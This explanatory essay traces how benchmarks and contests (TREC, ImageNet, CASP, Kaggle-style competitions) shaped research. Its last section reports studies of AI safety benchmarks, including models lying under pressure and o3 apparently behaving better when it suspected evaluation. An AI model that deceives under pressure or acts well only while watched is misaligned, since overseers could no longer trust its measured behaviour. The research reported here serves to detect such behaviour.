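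This is an estimate of money saved, not a direct measure of how much faster search improved. It depends on people who had used TREC for years judging how they would have fared without it, which they had never experienced, and those who had built their careers around TREC may have overstated its value. But the estimate leaves out most of the benefit to people who use search engines, which could be far larger than the savings it includes.

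NIST commissioned the study. Between 2000 and 2011, it had 16 of its programs assessed, and their average return was 47 to 1, though NIST says it chose programs that seemed to have had an impact on industry. TREC's return is modest by comparison, but the ratios may not count the same kinds of benefit, so the lower figure does not make TREC a poor investment.

Government money is less likely to explain the progress in search than in speech recognition. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put US public support for search research at about $29 million over two decades, or roughly $1.5 million a year. Private money is harder to rule out, because the web turned search into a huge business during the same years. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told the RTI team that TREC had helped to solve the field's main problems, but that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections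 failed to keep up with the search companies' own.

### ImageNet and the protein contest

In the ImageNet contest, a system got five guesses at the main object in a picture and was marked correct if any of them matched the label. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to about 15% in 2012, and by 2015 the best rate was 3.57%, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka.

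As on Switchboard, the pace of progress changed completely while the test stayed much the same. Koch and Peterson note that Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that graphics cards, which were behind AlexNet's success, could greatly speed up the training of neural networks, and that AlexNet was not the first network to use them. ImageNet made the advantage of large networks obvious, but it also supplied 1.3 million labelled images, and AlexNet would probably have done much worse without a dataset of that size. A benchmark is both a dataset and a competition, and we cannot tell from ImageNet's history how much each contributed to the progress.

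The evidence is clearer that the contest helped researchers choose between techniques. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalization because these techniques raised ImageNet scores. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and batch normalization keeps the numbers inside the network on a similar scale.

CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. Its organizers ask laboratories for structures that they have worked out but not yet published, so each round has a new test set that nobody can have trained on. The main metric checks how many of a protein's building blocks the prediction puts close to their true positions:

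GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82.

On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. In 2024, two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

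CASP's results in 2018 and 2020 are weaker evidence for benchmarks than they seem on their own, because the contest had already run for over twenty years, with a well-designed hidden test and long periods of slow progress. DeepMind brought deep learning, a lot of computing power and a large full-time team. It could also train on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive over decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to the contest. CASP may have contributed mainly by giving DeepMind a clear target and making its success very hard to dispute.

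### A contest that brought little progress

These cases are famous because they succeeded. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 is an exception. It used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years, and it asked teams to predict six outcomes for the children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. The final survey results were not yet public, so the test was hidden. The organizers received 160 submissions using a wide range of methods.

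The metric was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average in the training data. Always guessing the average scores about 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. A score of 0.19 sounds better than it is. It means that the model's typical error is only about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average, because √(1 − 0.19) is 0.9.

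Simple models with a few variables often did about as well as complicated ones. The ranking was also unstable. When the organizers redrew the test set at random from the same data, the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss several explanations. The data had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, which makes it easy for a model to learn coincidences. The survey also didn't ask about support from people outside the immediate family. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families found that strong support of this kind was apparently why one child had done better than predicted. Other events happened after the survey, so it could not have recorded them. Some outcomes may also be more predictable than these, since a later study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages.

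The contest ran only once, so we don't know what ten years of competition would have achieved. But if the data lacks the information needed for a good prediction, adding competitors won't help. Speech recordings and photographs contain nearly everything a system needs, because people can transcribe the recordings and name the objects in the photographs. This makes them much better suited to benchmarks.

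### How evaluations changed computational linguistics

Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky took a more systematic approach in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012). They used software to identify the topics of papers from 1980 to 2008 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, then followed researchers as they moved between topics.

They found four periods with distinct patterns. One, from 1989 to 1994, coincided with two series of US government evaluations, MUC (extracting facts from reports) and ATIS (spoken questions about air travel). These evaluations brought new people into the field, many of whom later worked on statistical methods, so the evaluations linked the older topics to the modern ones. The share of researchers who kept publishing in the field also rose steeply in this period, and again after 2002.

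This fits the idea that a shared task draws people together. But the study compares the field only with its own past, so other changes could also explain the result. The evaluations came with government grants, at a time when digital text was becoming plentiful and statistical methods were spreading from speech recognition. The archive also includes the proceedings of DARPA's own workshops from those years, so some of the "new" researchers may have been speech specialists already active elsewhere. And a change in who works on what doesn't show that the field progressed faster.

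### Experiments on contests

Economists have separated some of these influences by studying contests that are small enough to repeat. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) analyzed 9,661 programming contests on the website TopCoder. When more people competed, each tended to try less hard, presumably because the chance of winning was smaller. But a larger crowd was also more likely to include someone with an exceptional solution. On problems where it was unclear which approach would work, this second effect was stronger, so extra competitors improved the best result, but they did not improve it on routine problems. The researchers did not assign people to contests at random, so differences between the contests could explain part of these results.

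In 2013, Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues reported on a two-week contest to write a program that analyzes gene sequences, a problem from immunology. The participants, few of whom were biologists, produced 89 different approaches, and 30 entries beat MegaBLAST, a standard program from the US National Institutes of Health. The best were more accurate and about a thousand times faster. However, MegaBLAST is a general tool, while the entrants could specialize in one problem. The comparison also doesn't show what a few good programmers would have achieved if they had been hired to do the work.

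Boudreau and Lakhani then directly tested the effect of sharing solutions during a contest. They divided 733 people into matched groups to work on a bioinformatics problem. In some groups, participants could see and reuse each other's solutions as they worked, while in others the solutions stayed secret until the end. With open solutions, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, but their programs performed better on average because they concentrated on the approaches that worked best. People in the groups with secret solutions tried a wider variety of approaches.

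The groups had the same problem, the same time and the same kind of participants, so money, data and faster computers cannot explain the difference. The result equally supports Donoho's view that disclosure speeds up improvement and Koch and Peterson's worry that the field will settle on one approach too soon. Two weeks is too short to show whether the abandoned approaches would eventually have won.

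Every group in that experiment received scores, so it could not measure the effect of a ranking. Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall studied that effect in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021), using data from Kaggle and from student competitions. They concluded that a public leaderboard improves results on average, though it makes some participants give up. This is probably the most direct evidence that a leaderboard itself matters. But the participants competed for a few weeks on a problem somebody else had defined, which is quite unlike deciding what to study for the next five years.

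### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Researchers in AI safety have tried to use shared benchmarks to make models more honest, less biased and harder to misuse. Hendrycks and Woodside were partly addressing these researchers when they advised creating a metric for a neglected problem. But models are improving quickly anyway, and if a safety score rises with general ability, teams can climb the leaderboard without doing any safety research.

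Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, measured how often this happens in *Safetywashing* (2024). They tested dozens of language models in three steps:

1. They ran the models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They combined these scores into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis. This chooses the weights so that the combined score captures as much as possible of the difference between models. It captured about three quarters.
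3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores.

The correlation with capability was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. A team that announced progress on either might therefore have done little more than train a more capable model. Tests of social bias and of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules, correlated much less with capability. On WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were less safe.

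A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine will give less dangerous medical advice. "Safetywashing" is concerned with where to put scarce effort, because developers will improve such scores for commercial reasons whether or not anyone works on safety. The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. Across models ranging from weak to strong, almost any two tests that reward knowledge will look closely related, but the relationship may be looser among the best models.

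The obvious response is to design tests that separate the two. Ren and others built the *MASK* benchmark (2025) to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it would normally answer, then pressured it to say something else, for example by telling it to defend a company's reputation. The model counted as lying only if it contradicted its earlier answer, so ignorance did not lower its score. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so winning a competition based on such a test would require something other than scaling up.

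MLCommons, an industry group, has built a safety benchmark that is closer to GLUE. *AILuminate*, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. It keeps half of its 24,000 prompts hidden, uses automatic judges, and grades each system against reference models. It has the usual problems of automatic judging, and it mostly tests single replies, although models now often work as agents over many steps.

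Another problem with safety tests, which SQuAD never had, is that a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

This can distort a measured improvement. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and when the researchers made it more aware of this, it broke the rules less. Some of the drop may therefore be better behavior only during tests, which hiding the questions in advance doesn't prevent.
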